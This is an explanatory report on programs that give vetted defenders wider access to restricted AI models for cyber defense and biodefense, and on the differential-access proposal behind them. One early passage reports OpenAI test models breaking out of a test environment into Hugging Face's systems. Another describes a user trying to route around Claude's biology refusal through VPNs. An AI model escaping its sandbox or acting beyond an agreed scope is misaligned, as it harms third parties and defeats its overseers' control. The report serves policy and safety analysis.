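Because permission belongs to the account, anyone who steals the account gets the permission too. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant logins. Organizations could instead certify that their own login systems resisted phishing. From September 1, it required every individual Daybreak account to have a hardware security key, a physical device the user needs to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. The key gives much less protection against an intruder who already controls a defender's computer, and none against a member who lied about their purpose.

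For those cases, OpenAI depends on monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal declarations by the customer. It may restrict the permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do. That could be a problem for a security firm whose clients don't let anyone else store their code. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added monitoring and has the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work.

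Checking the user's intentions doesn't help if the model exceeds its instructions. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reported that OpenAI had been testing them with reduced cyber refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, and no customer was running the test. But Red customers also use models that refuse less, so a model could attack a system outside the agreed scope even if the tester is honest.

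OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to turn on a review step that can block risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the newest model was trained to stay within the scope researchers set, and that this training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The company cites its internal benchmarks as evidence of improvement.

### Fifty partners or thousands of accounts

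Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* described Anthropic's policy in May as restrictive and OpenAI's as open. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners, while OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, and relaxed its safeguards for people whose identities it had verified.

Anthropic's choice limited how many defenders got access. A security team outside the first group had to wait, however trustworthy it was, and the June expansion brought the total to only about 200 organizations. OpenAI could approve anyone who met its criteria, and it planned to automate more of the checking over time.

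OpenAI's choice gave it far more accounts that could be misused. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one approved account in 1,000 is stolen or belongs to someone dishonest in a given year. The chance of at least one such account is about 5% among 50 accounts and about 95% among 3,000, where the expected number is three. One Glasswing partner may give access to hundreds of employees, so the real gap is probably smaller.

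A stolen account could also do more harm in Glasswing than in ordinary Trusted Access. Glasswing accounts gave access to a model that was unavailable anywhere else, whereas ordinary Trusted Access meant fewer refusals from a model that was already public. A user who can get around the public safeguards doesn't need an approved account. Ordinary Trusted Access also gave defenders a smaller head start, because it put them ahead only of attackers whom the refusals stopped.

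The two designs have become more alike since then. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more willing and better able to find zero-days and write exploits, and reserved it for Red. The specialized model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that included writing up the findings, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-6 Cyber started with a limited number of customers, much as Mythos Preview had, and Anthropic opened applications to any security team in October.

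Both companies also let security firms build restricted models into their own products. OpenAI presents this as a way for organizations to benefit without setting up a specialized AI program. By early September its partners had announced more than 35 products and services. Customers don't need to know how to use the model well, and OpenAI has fewer accounts to watch, but it relies on its partners to notice misuse.

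Google's restriction of Gemini Cyber to vetted defenders is comparable in principle, but that alone doesn't show how Google vets applicants, how many it has admitted or what they have fixed. Google's approach therefore adds little evidence so far on whether narrow or broad access works better.

### Users approved, flaws fixed

By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). OpenAI publishes these enrollment figures but no total for the flaws that approved users have found or fixed. Growth in enrollment is also hard to track, because OpenAI was expanding to "thousands" of individuals in April and still used that word in November.

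OpenAI does publish results for Patch the Planet, a much smaller effort in which specialists from the security company Trail of Bits and elsewhere work with the models and check what the models find. The November 1 copy of OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 65 open-source projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That is 69% of the patches, or about one accepted patch for every four issues.

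That looks better than Anthropic's scans, where 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch in November, but the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI counts issues "surfaced for validation", some of which may not be real or may never reach a maintainer, and one patch can fix several issues. Anthropic was also dealing with far more projects. Still, the comparison supports what Stenberg's experience with curl suggested, that maintainers can act faster when someone else has checked the finding and prepared a good patch. It is little evidence of how well Trusted Access works, because the hired experts did work that an ordinary approved user would have to do alone.

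The same caution applies to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for scanning code. OpenAI said in April that the tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high- and critical-severity flaws. That is a large number of actual fixes, but "contributed to" is vague, and OpenAI didn't say how many of the tool's users had Trusted Access.

OpenAI's researchers have also used the restricted models to find software flaws. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, they found two zero-days in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed one of them, CVE-2026-15903. With GPT-6 Cyber, they found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed 271 that it found with Mythos Preview, so one search with a strong model was not enough, either because it missed many vulnerabilities or because new code introduced more.

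Accounts of the biggest result, in the Linux kernel, conflict. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as reporting that GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities and that the owners had patched everything it found. It also cites a weaker claim from TechCrunch, that OpenAI had prepared patches covering 948 potential issues. The second claim is easier to believe because the first would have required kernel maintainers to review hundreds of changes. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue, not counting the maintainers' time.

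Government agencies provide better evidence of what approved users can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. Fixes for all four are public. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used the models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. Its staff tested each flaw on real equipment, MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. Owners still have to update their routers, but few of the other results include fixes that have been released and confirmed to work.

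ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. The reviewers used models from several companies, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI's models alone. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which shows how much it relies on the models but not what it has repaired.

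### Who should get to defend themselves

OpenAI wants to grant access by objective criteria rather than choose defenders one by one, so that no company has to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It argues that small organizations have as good a claim as large ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* quotes a post in which Altman said it was important to start helping companies secure themselves quickly. On August 27, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI developers to give defenders responsible access and help in using it. The signatories worried that time was running out to act before a serious escalation in AI-enabled attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*.

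Some security researchers want OpenAI to loosen the limits on Daybreak Blue. They told TechCrunch that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. This is a good argument when the open model is nearly as capable as the restricted one. If the restricted model is much better, its refusals still keep attackers from getting help they can't get elsewhere.

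The main argument against wider access is Anthropic's warning about what a malicious user can do with direct access. Beals's call for continuous checks on Glasswing's members applies even more to a program with thousands of members. A passport photo can prove who someone was on the day they applied, but not that they own the system they are testing or that the same person is still using the account six months later.

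O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, thinks OpenAI was right not to release GPT-6 Cyber to everyone, because misuse would spread faster than maintainers could review code. But he warns that vetting favors companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the independent maintainers whose code they depend on have to deal with whatever the new tools find. OpenAI invites individuals and open-source maintainers to apply, so price is less of a barrier than he implies, and maintainers' lack of time is a bigger one.

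OpenAI has tried to address shortages of both money and expertise. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for water systems, power grids, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. The subsidy is credit for OpenAI's products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. A small water utility may struggle to use the credit in that time if it has nobody to test the fixes.

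Broad access is easiest to justify for Daybreak Blue. Its users work with general-purpose models, and OpenAI's own test suggests that a dishonest member would get very little help with the most dangerous requests. Broad access is harder to justify for Daybreak Red, because GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of those requests. A mistake in vetting could give an attacker nearly everything a professional tester gets, so starting GPT-6 Cyber with a small group was sensible, even for a company that argues for broad access.

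## Biodefense: early access where a fix cannot be downloaded

By mid-2025, before Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber existed, Anthropic was exempting some users from its biology safeguards and OpenAI was planning something similar. The reasoning was much the same as in computer security, since a model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous could also help someone design a vaccine against it. But a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone, so a head start on the model helps defenders less than it does in computer security.

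### Who gets more than the public

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI published its plan in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company expected its next models to reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological threat. It would train them to explain the science to the public, but not to give step-by-step instructions or help with failed experiments. Vetted institutions would get "maximally helpful" models for work on diagnostics and countermeasures (vaccines and treatments).

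A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, praises OpenAI for choosing that rating without definitive evidence of risk.

Anthropic took a similar approach, and by May 2025 was already letting some users reach models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. It became much stricter with Fable 5, which it released to the public with almost all biology questions blocked. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and education requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so professional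 biologists could not do their main work with Fable 5.

The companies now offer these routes around the public limits:

| Program | Who may qualify | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI contract | More detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose research fits their stated mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
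| GPT-Rosalind, from April 2026 | Selected companies, and some US and allied government teams | OpenAI's specialized life-sciences model |
| Rosalind Biodefense, from May 2026 | Developers of defensive tools, in any country | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, and help with launching the tools |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

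Only Rosalind Biodefense is specifically for defense. The other programs also serve drug companies and university laboratories, whose work may help in an epidemic but usually has another purpose. Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Approval doesn't remove every limit. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the models still block answers associated with weapons. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, excludes "dangerous gain-of-function research", US policy's term for certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

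Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll the first members of its program. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organizations could use the model. By late November, researchers could apply to use the advanced biology capabilities of Anthropic's newest restricted model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

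### Vetting a biologist

The biology programs rely more on the applicant's institution because virologists have no equivalent of the written permission that a security tester can get from a system's owner. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* calls for proof of identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also sets out controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular access reviews and a named person who oversees use of the program. Members must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

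These checks should stop an impostor with no connection to a laboratory, but they are weaker against a real scientist whose project is dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user connected to a military research institute who asked Claude for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

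That applicant could have had a real employer and a purpose that fitted the employer's mission. Anthropic didn't name the scientists or institutions in its report, partly because exposure might harm legitimate research. This suggests that it was hard to be sure of their intentions. Even legitimate work such as producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A reviewer therefore has to judge the project as well as the applicant, and keep judging it as the work changes.

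NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) tries to develop rules for specialized tools, such as models that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. Many of these tools come from universities, which often publish them for anyone to download. A university could vet users of its future models, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for control at an earlier stage, through tighter limits on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training.

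### Partners, money and one laboratory result

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026, a date given by Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. The first partners cover quite different parts of biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes their plans:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to screen DNA orders, wanted to test whether the model could write detailed assessments of suspicious sequences.
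- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining whether it could help scientists choose better candidates for treatments and connect computer simulations with laboratory results.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build it into a system for screening altered enzymes.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, received access for its effort to make new vaccines faster, including against an Ebola outbreak then under way.

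The announcements name capable partners but don't yet report a vaccine, test or treatment that a partner completed because it had the model. This is unsurprising, since they described plans on the day of the launch. In its June action plan, OpenAI promised to measure the effects on real defensive work and to publish general findings where that was safe. It said others should judge its work by outcomes including earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures.

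The closest thing to a result comes from Anthropic's own researchers. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it to design proteins that would bind tightly to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

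One target was a protein from Nipah, a virus that spreads from bats to people and often kills them. On Nipah and two other targets, the best designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in earlier competitions. But for Nipah, Anthropic compared its design only with entries aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design aimed at a different part bound about as strongly as Anthropic's.

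This is good evidence that the model can speed up an early stage of drug design, but it doesn't show that any of the proteins would be safe in a person or stop an infection. No biodefense group was using the access program. The restricted model's advantage may also be brief. On Anthropic's protein-design benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, while Opus 5.5, a model from the company's less powerful family, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Verified biologists may therefore gain more from looser safeguards than from having the newest model.

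#### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain has made the largest commitment so far. On October 24, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new laboratory backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The full text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, divides this into £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will provide their share as computing, credits for their models, trusted access and technical support. The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing countermeasures faster.

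Up to two thirds of the backing is therefore help with using AI, which can't pay for a clinical trial or a vaccine factory. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million from the government for biological surveillance and countermeasures, but says details of the laboratory's remit and operations had not yet emerged.

### DNA screening: a biological defense that updates like software

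Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Many run each order through software that looks for genes from dangerous organisms, and a person reviews the orders it flags. This screening can stop someone from buying a dangerous gene, and developers can repair the software without a clinical trial.

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein-design tools could defeat such programs. Their study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025. They chose 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, and used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions. They then ran the sequences through four screening programs. They never made the proteins, so they relied on predictions of which versions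 would still work.

At first, the programs did not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and their performance varied widely. The researchers reported the weakness privately to the software's developers and the US government, much as security researchers do under coordinated disclosure, and worked with the developers on an update. The updated programs detected, on average, 97% of the versions predicted to be most likely to keep their harmful function.

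The remaining 3% still got through, and the 97% applies only to the designs most likely to work, not to all 70,000. The 3% miss rate is also not an attacker's chance of success, because some of the missed designs would probably fail in a laboratory and an attacker would still need to turn the DNA into something usable. But later design tools may produce proteins that are harder to recognize, so the developers will have to keep testing.

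Staff from screening developers and DNA companies co-wrote the study. Their involvement helped get the update made, but people who fixed the programs also helped measure how well the fix worked. An independent test on designs the developers had never seen would be stronger evidence.

Publishing all the data would let others check the results and improve their own software, but it might also help someone evade screening. The researchers therefore published the main findings in the journal and gave the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that NTI helped to create. Other researchers have to apply to the nonprofit for this material. It reviews who is asking and why, and grants different levels of access according to how sensitive the material is. Microsoft provided money to keep this arrangement going.

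This is the best measured success in AI biodefense, but it is weak evidence for restricted access to models. Microsoft's researchers used tools that anyone could download, so an attacker could have found the same weakness at any time. Defenders were ahead because the researchers looked for the weakness, kept it private and worked with the people who could repair it.

A restricted model might still help with the next weakness. Fourth Eon tries to screen sequences by what they would do rather than by how closely they resemble known threats. That is a sensible response to redesigned proteins, and early access would let the company test its software against a stronger model before attackers had one. DNA companies would then have to install the improved software, which wouldn't help at companies that don't screen their orders.

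### Why a vaccine is not a patch

Even a slow software repair needs little besides people's time and computers. The remaining steps differ greatly for a vaccine:

| | Software patch | Screening update | New vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the problem | Search the code | Test the program on designed sequences | Identify a pathogen, or prepare for a likely one |
| Checking the fix | Run the software and review the change | Measure missed threats and false alarms | Laboratory work, animal studies and human trials |
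| Making copies | Copy a file | Copy a file | Manufacture doses and check their quality |
| Protecting people | Users install it | DNA companies install it | Health services give it to people |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little time design can take. Moderna settled on the design about two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI model that produced the design instantly would have saved about two days. US regulators authorized the vaccine about eleven months later, on December 18.

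The example somewhat understates how much AI could help, because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which protein to target. For a less familiar pathogen, finding the target could take years, and a good model might shorten that considerably. Suppose a project needs three months of research and twelve months of trials and manufacture. If a model makes the research ten times as fast, the project takes 12.3 months instead of 15, a saving of 18%. If the research would otherwise take three years, the same speedup cuts the total from 48 months to 15.6.

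Finding better drug candidates might help even more than finding them faster. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that most drugs fail their trials. A model that helped researchers avoid a candidate that would have failed could save years, but nobody can show that until enough candidates have gone through trials. When Axios reported on GPT-Rosalind's launch in April, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the last large tests before approval.

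Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the final test in biology would remain real laboratory work for a while. OpenAI's action plan makes the same point, stating that "Biology is physical". Diagnostics are usually ready sooner than vaccines because they aren't injected into people, but a laboratory still has to check them on real samples and a factory has to make them.

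#### Attackers need laboratories too

Physical work slows attackers as well. Someone who gets a capable model might launch a cyberattack the same day, but someone who gets dangerous biological advice still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to use them. Defenders may therefore have more time than their head start in model access alone would give them.

How much longer depends on the attacker. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programs. Those states already have laboratories, so they could quickly put a model's advice to use. They also don't need to prove that a weapon is safe, win a regulator's approval or make a dose for every person in a country.

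Another disadvantage in biodefense is that defenders can't test their work as freely as a software company, which can attack its own product to find the flaws. A biologist can't responsibly create a more dangerous virus just to see whether a vaccine would stop it, and OpenAI excludes such work from approved uses. Defenders therefore have to prepare for many possible threats without being able to test most of them.

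OpenAI's plan includes defenses that can work even when the threat isn't known in advance, such as better respirators, cleaner indoor air and monitoring of the environment for pathogens. Multi-factor authentication and thorough logs have the same advantage in computer security. A model can help design or plan the biological defenses, but someone still has to buy and install the equipment.

### What six months could buy

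Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told The Irish Times that he expected AI in biology to have its "Mythos moment" within a year. That is a forecast, but it makes six months a reasonable period to consider. If a biodefense group got a model half a year before attackers had anything comparable, it might plausibly accomplish the following:

| Work | What could be ready after six months | Evidence that the model helped |
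| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | An update that DNA companies have installed | More threats caught on an independent test, without many more false alarms |
| Outbreak detection | Better analysis of data that health agencies already collect | Earlier detection in a blind test on past outbreaks |
| Diagnostics | A test design that works on real samples | A shorter time from genome to working test, with equal accuracy |
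| Vaccines and treatments | Candidates with laboratory or early animal results | More successful candidates than a similar team produced without the model |
| Outbreak planning | A plan that officials have practiced | Faster or better decisions in an exercise |

Screening is the most promising, because a group could finish a fix and put it into use before the head start ended. Outbreak detection comes next where the data already exist, since better analysis won't help much in a region that collects no samples. A vaccine group could also make real progress, but its vaccine would probably be years from protecting people unless an emergency sped up the trials, as happened in 2020.

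To show that the head start mattered, a group would need a point of comparison. It could time its work before getting the model, then time similar tasks done with the model. A better test would randomly assign teams either the restricted model or the best public one, and have outside experts judge the results without knowing which model each team used. If both sets of teams did equally well, the restricted access added nothing, even if AI helped them all.

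OpenAI's action plan already calls for measurements that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress, and for tests in preparedness exercises. The British laboratory could run some of these comparisons, since it expects access to several companies' models and will work with national biosecurity centers. It would depend on the companies' credits, which is a reason to agree before the tests begin on the measures and on publishing bad results.

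Access is also risky if vetting fails. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help, so its strongest biology capabilities remain restricted. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, a policy research organization, argues that no single safeguard can prevent misuse. RAND recommends several layers, including limiting access and screening the materials an attacker would need. Better DNA screening would therefore help even if a malicious user got through the vetting.

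Screening developers therefore have the strongest claim to the earliest access. They can benefit from a short lead, they can measure the improvement with harmless computer tests, and they don't need the model's help with growing or altering a pathogen. Vaccine researchers also have a good claim, but they need dependable access over several years more than a six-month lead.

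## The differential access proposal and the defenders left out

Every developer of a restricted model must choose who gets access first. Ranking biodefense groups by what each could do with a head start is one example. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers a general method for making that choice in computer security. Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published it eleven months before Project Glasswing, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. They coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI systems so that defenders gain more than attackers.

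The report argues that developers considered how criminals might misuse a capability but did not systematically consider which defenders could use it safely. Withholding a capability from everyone would not keep it from attackers for long, since they could use an open model slightly behind the best ones, steal a better one or build their own. Defenders would then be unprepared for attacks that use it, a danger the report calls an "offensive overhang."

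### Three approaches, from open to closed

| Approach | Suitable models | Who gets access | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote Access | Those with modest skills, such as open models already have | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Criminals get the capability too, with little oversight |
| Manage Access | Those of medium risk | Vetted users, often in tiers | Vetting is complicated, and may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
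| Deny by Default | Those that could give a small criminal group the skills of a state | A select few defenders, or in the extreme only the developer and governments | Most defenders are unprepared if an attacker gets something similar |

To choose among them, a developer first rates the model on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). The developer rates each kind of work separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another counts as a 5. The rating also has to account for outsiders cheaply improving the model with extra tools or training. Good safeguards can lower the rating.

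Ee and colleagues use skill as a substitute for harm on this scale because estimating harm would require detailed studies of who might attack whom, and at what cost. They acknowledge that without such studies it is hard to justify any particular level of restriction. This is a serious gap, because a developer can use the method to judge whether one model is riskier than another, but not to decide where to draw the line between two approaches.

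The developer then rates defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity means how secure an organization is and how well it could put an AI tool to use. Criticality means how much depends on it. Three groups get priority:

- Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft and Cloudflare, rate highly on both.
- Low-maturity critical actors, including many power and water companies, matter a great deal but have little capacity to adopt new tools.
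- Force multipliers, such as independent researchers, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in software that many people use.

The first two groups have priority over the third. However, the more capable a model is, the more mature a defender's security usually has to be to get access. A water company with weak security therefore needs help, but that weakness is also a reason to refuse it the model. The report proposes helping such companies through others, including the makers of their equipment and the firms that monitor their networks.

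### A rapid response force, step by step

The report includes four example schemes. One gives early access to companies that build security products for infrastructure. Another lets approved researchers request exploits that the model refuses to write for the public. In the most restrictive scheme, the model's owner keeps it and runs simulated attacks on defenders' systems as a service. The remaining scheme, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders, would work like this:

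1. The developer finds that its model is good at discovering flaws, writing patches or detecting intruders.
2. It sets a goal of removing flaws before software goes on sale, because patching a product that millions of people have installed can take months.
3. It picks a small group of mature organizations whose products many others rely on.
4. It chooses Manage Access, so that the members can use the model directly.
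5. The members experiment together and quickly build prototypes. Governments may pay for some of the work and protect the members from certain antitrust claims, since competitors would be cooperating.
6. The developer verifies users' identities and monitors what they do. It may also remove skills they don't need, such as biology, in case an employee turns out to be dishonest.

The members also need a way to cooperate without showing each other their trade secrets.

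### How Glasswing and Trusted Access compare

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that Anthropic's program closely resembles this scheme. Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had in mind as members, became Glasswing partners. But the 2025 scheme aimed mainly to catch flaws before release, while many of Glasswing's published results concern software already in use, so customers have to install patches.

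The report's own criteria may even have put Mythos Preview under Deny by Default. One example for that class is a system that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that the usual disclosure process stops working. By November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic were shortening their disclosure periods for much the same reason. Anthropic still let its partners use the model directly. Its open-source scans, which give maintainers only the findings, fit the stricter approach better.

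OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber closely matches the scheme for approved researchers. Both relax the limits on exploit requests for users who prove their identity, use stronger logins and accept more monitoring. But Ee and colleagues want a developer to start with a specific security problem and then find the defenders best placed to solve it, while OpenAI prefers to admit anyone who meets its criteria.

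They also expected independent researchers to be among the first to lose access when a model became much more capable, because there are so many of them to oversee. OpenAI's decision to start GPT-6 Cyber with a limited number of customers roughly fits that prediction.

The proposal and the programs also differ in cost. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt object in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Glasswing and Trusted Access concentrate on the most capable and expensive models. They estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. A utility could run a smaller model about 25 times for the price of one Mythos scan. Whether that is a better deal depends on how many of the same flaws the smaller model finds, which the memo doesn't estimate.

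### Why access alone is not enough

By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon believed that developers were doing only half of what differential access requires. Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers, but neither had a concrete plan for turning model access into protection for the organizations that needed it most.

They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, many people died. Defenders likewise gain little from early access if they don't use the time to prepare.

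The proposal's greatest concern is for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which have long underinvested in security and got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce. AI could change that by making attacks cheaper. Even with free access to a model, a hospital still needs someone who can supervise it, test the patches it suggests and install them without interrupting care. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers.

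These organizations may also need help with configuration more than help finding software flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five past attacks on infrastructure. In three, the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability. Colonial Pipeline, for example, had not required multi-factor authentication for remote access. In the other two, software flaws played a part, but poor configuration mattered more. Five chosen examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a tool for listing equipment and checking its settings could help a water company sooner than a model that finds zero-days.

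Ee and Kraprayoon call for a government-backed program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines quickly. The first step would be to decide whom to help first. Priority could go to security and cloud companies that already serve many customers, or to services whose failure would do the most damage, mainly energy, water, transport and communications. Recovery time also matters, since a power grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to repair.

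The program would then turn general models into tools that these organizations can use. National laboratories could supply digital twins (detailed simulations of real equipment) so that nobody has to test a new tool on a working power station. Operators would try the tools and report problems, and people would keep control of important decisions until the tools had proved reliable. Governments could fund this work directly or promise to buy tools that met a set standard.

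Many operators would still be unable to install the tools themselves. The paper therefore suggests sending engineers to work on site, as the data company Palantir does for its military and intelligence customers. A national service program could train more of these engineers. Anthropic's Cyber Mission adopted part of this idea in October.

The comparison with vaccines makes the task look easier than it is. The same vaccine works for most people, but every hospital and port has its own mix of old and new equipment, so someone has to adapt a tool to each. That strengthens the case for sending engineers but also makes sending them more expensive. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that even a modest rise in cybercrime, which already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide, would cost far more than the program, but they don't estimate the program's cost or how much crime it would prevent.

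### UPGRADE: preparing hospitals to install patches

Their main example of a government doing this work is UPGRADE, a program that ARPA-H launched in 2024 to build automatic patching tools for hospitals. Its manager is Andrew Carney, who also ran DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Georgia Tech and Trail of Bits, which lead two of UPGRADE's ten teams, took part in that contest.

Hospitals have trouble installing patches because an update can take a machine offline while patients need it or break its connection to another system. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, attentive makers of consumer products patch flaws in days or weeks, but patching health care technology at scale can take more than a year. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives an average of 491 days for critical updates to hospital equipment. At that pace, a patch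 released on the first day of a year-long head start would reach the average machine about four months after the head start ended.

ARPA-H wants to cut the delay to days. TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* describes how one of the projects is supposed to work. Georgia Tech researchers are working with three Georgia health care organizations, Emory Healthcare, Hamilton Health Care System and Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. They map a hospital's network and use the map to build a simulation of the whole hospital. When someone finds a flaw, the team writes a patch or another defense and tries it in the simulation. If an MRI scanner stops working there, the team can correct the fix before it affects patients.

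This would give hospitals a safe place to test patches, which many infrastructure operators lack. But it works only if the simulation is accurate. Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads the project, says a laboratory can't reproduce the variety of devices and connections in a real hospital. A patch might pass every simulated test and still disable a machine missing from the map.

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists other teams working on different parts of the problem. The company Galois plans to protect vulnerable devices by modifying them or the network around them, while disrupting care as little as possible. Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical equipment, intends to simulate patients and staff too, so that a hospital can find the least disruptive time for an update.

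ARPA-H planned to spend more than $50 million on the program and has initially committed up to $43 million to the ten teams, which must meet milestones to receive it. Northeastern University reports a budget of up to $19 million for its simulations of thousands of medical devices, and Georgia Tech's contract is for up to $12 million. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) announces up to $7 million, and Siemens Healthineers has $6.9 million for its first phase. These four budgets total up to $44.9 million, more than the initial commitment to all ten teams, so some of them probably include later phases that ARPA-H has not yet committed to fund.

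So far the teams have mostly announced plans. Georgia Tech's project was in its first year of about three when TechTarget described it, and Siemens Healthineers announced its agreement only in June 2026. None of these announcements reports that a hospital has installed a patch faster because of UPGRADE, which is unsurprising this early.

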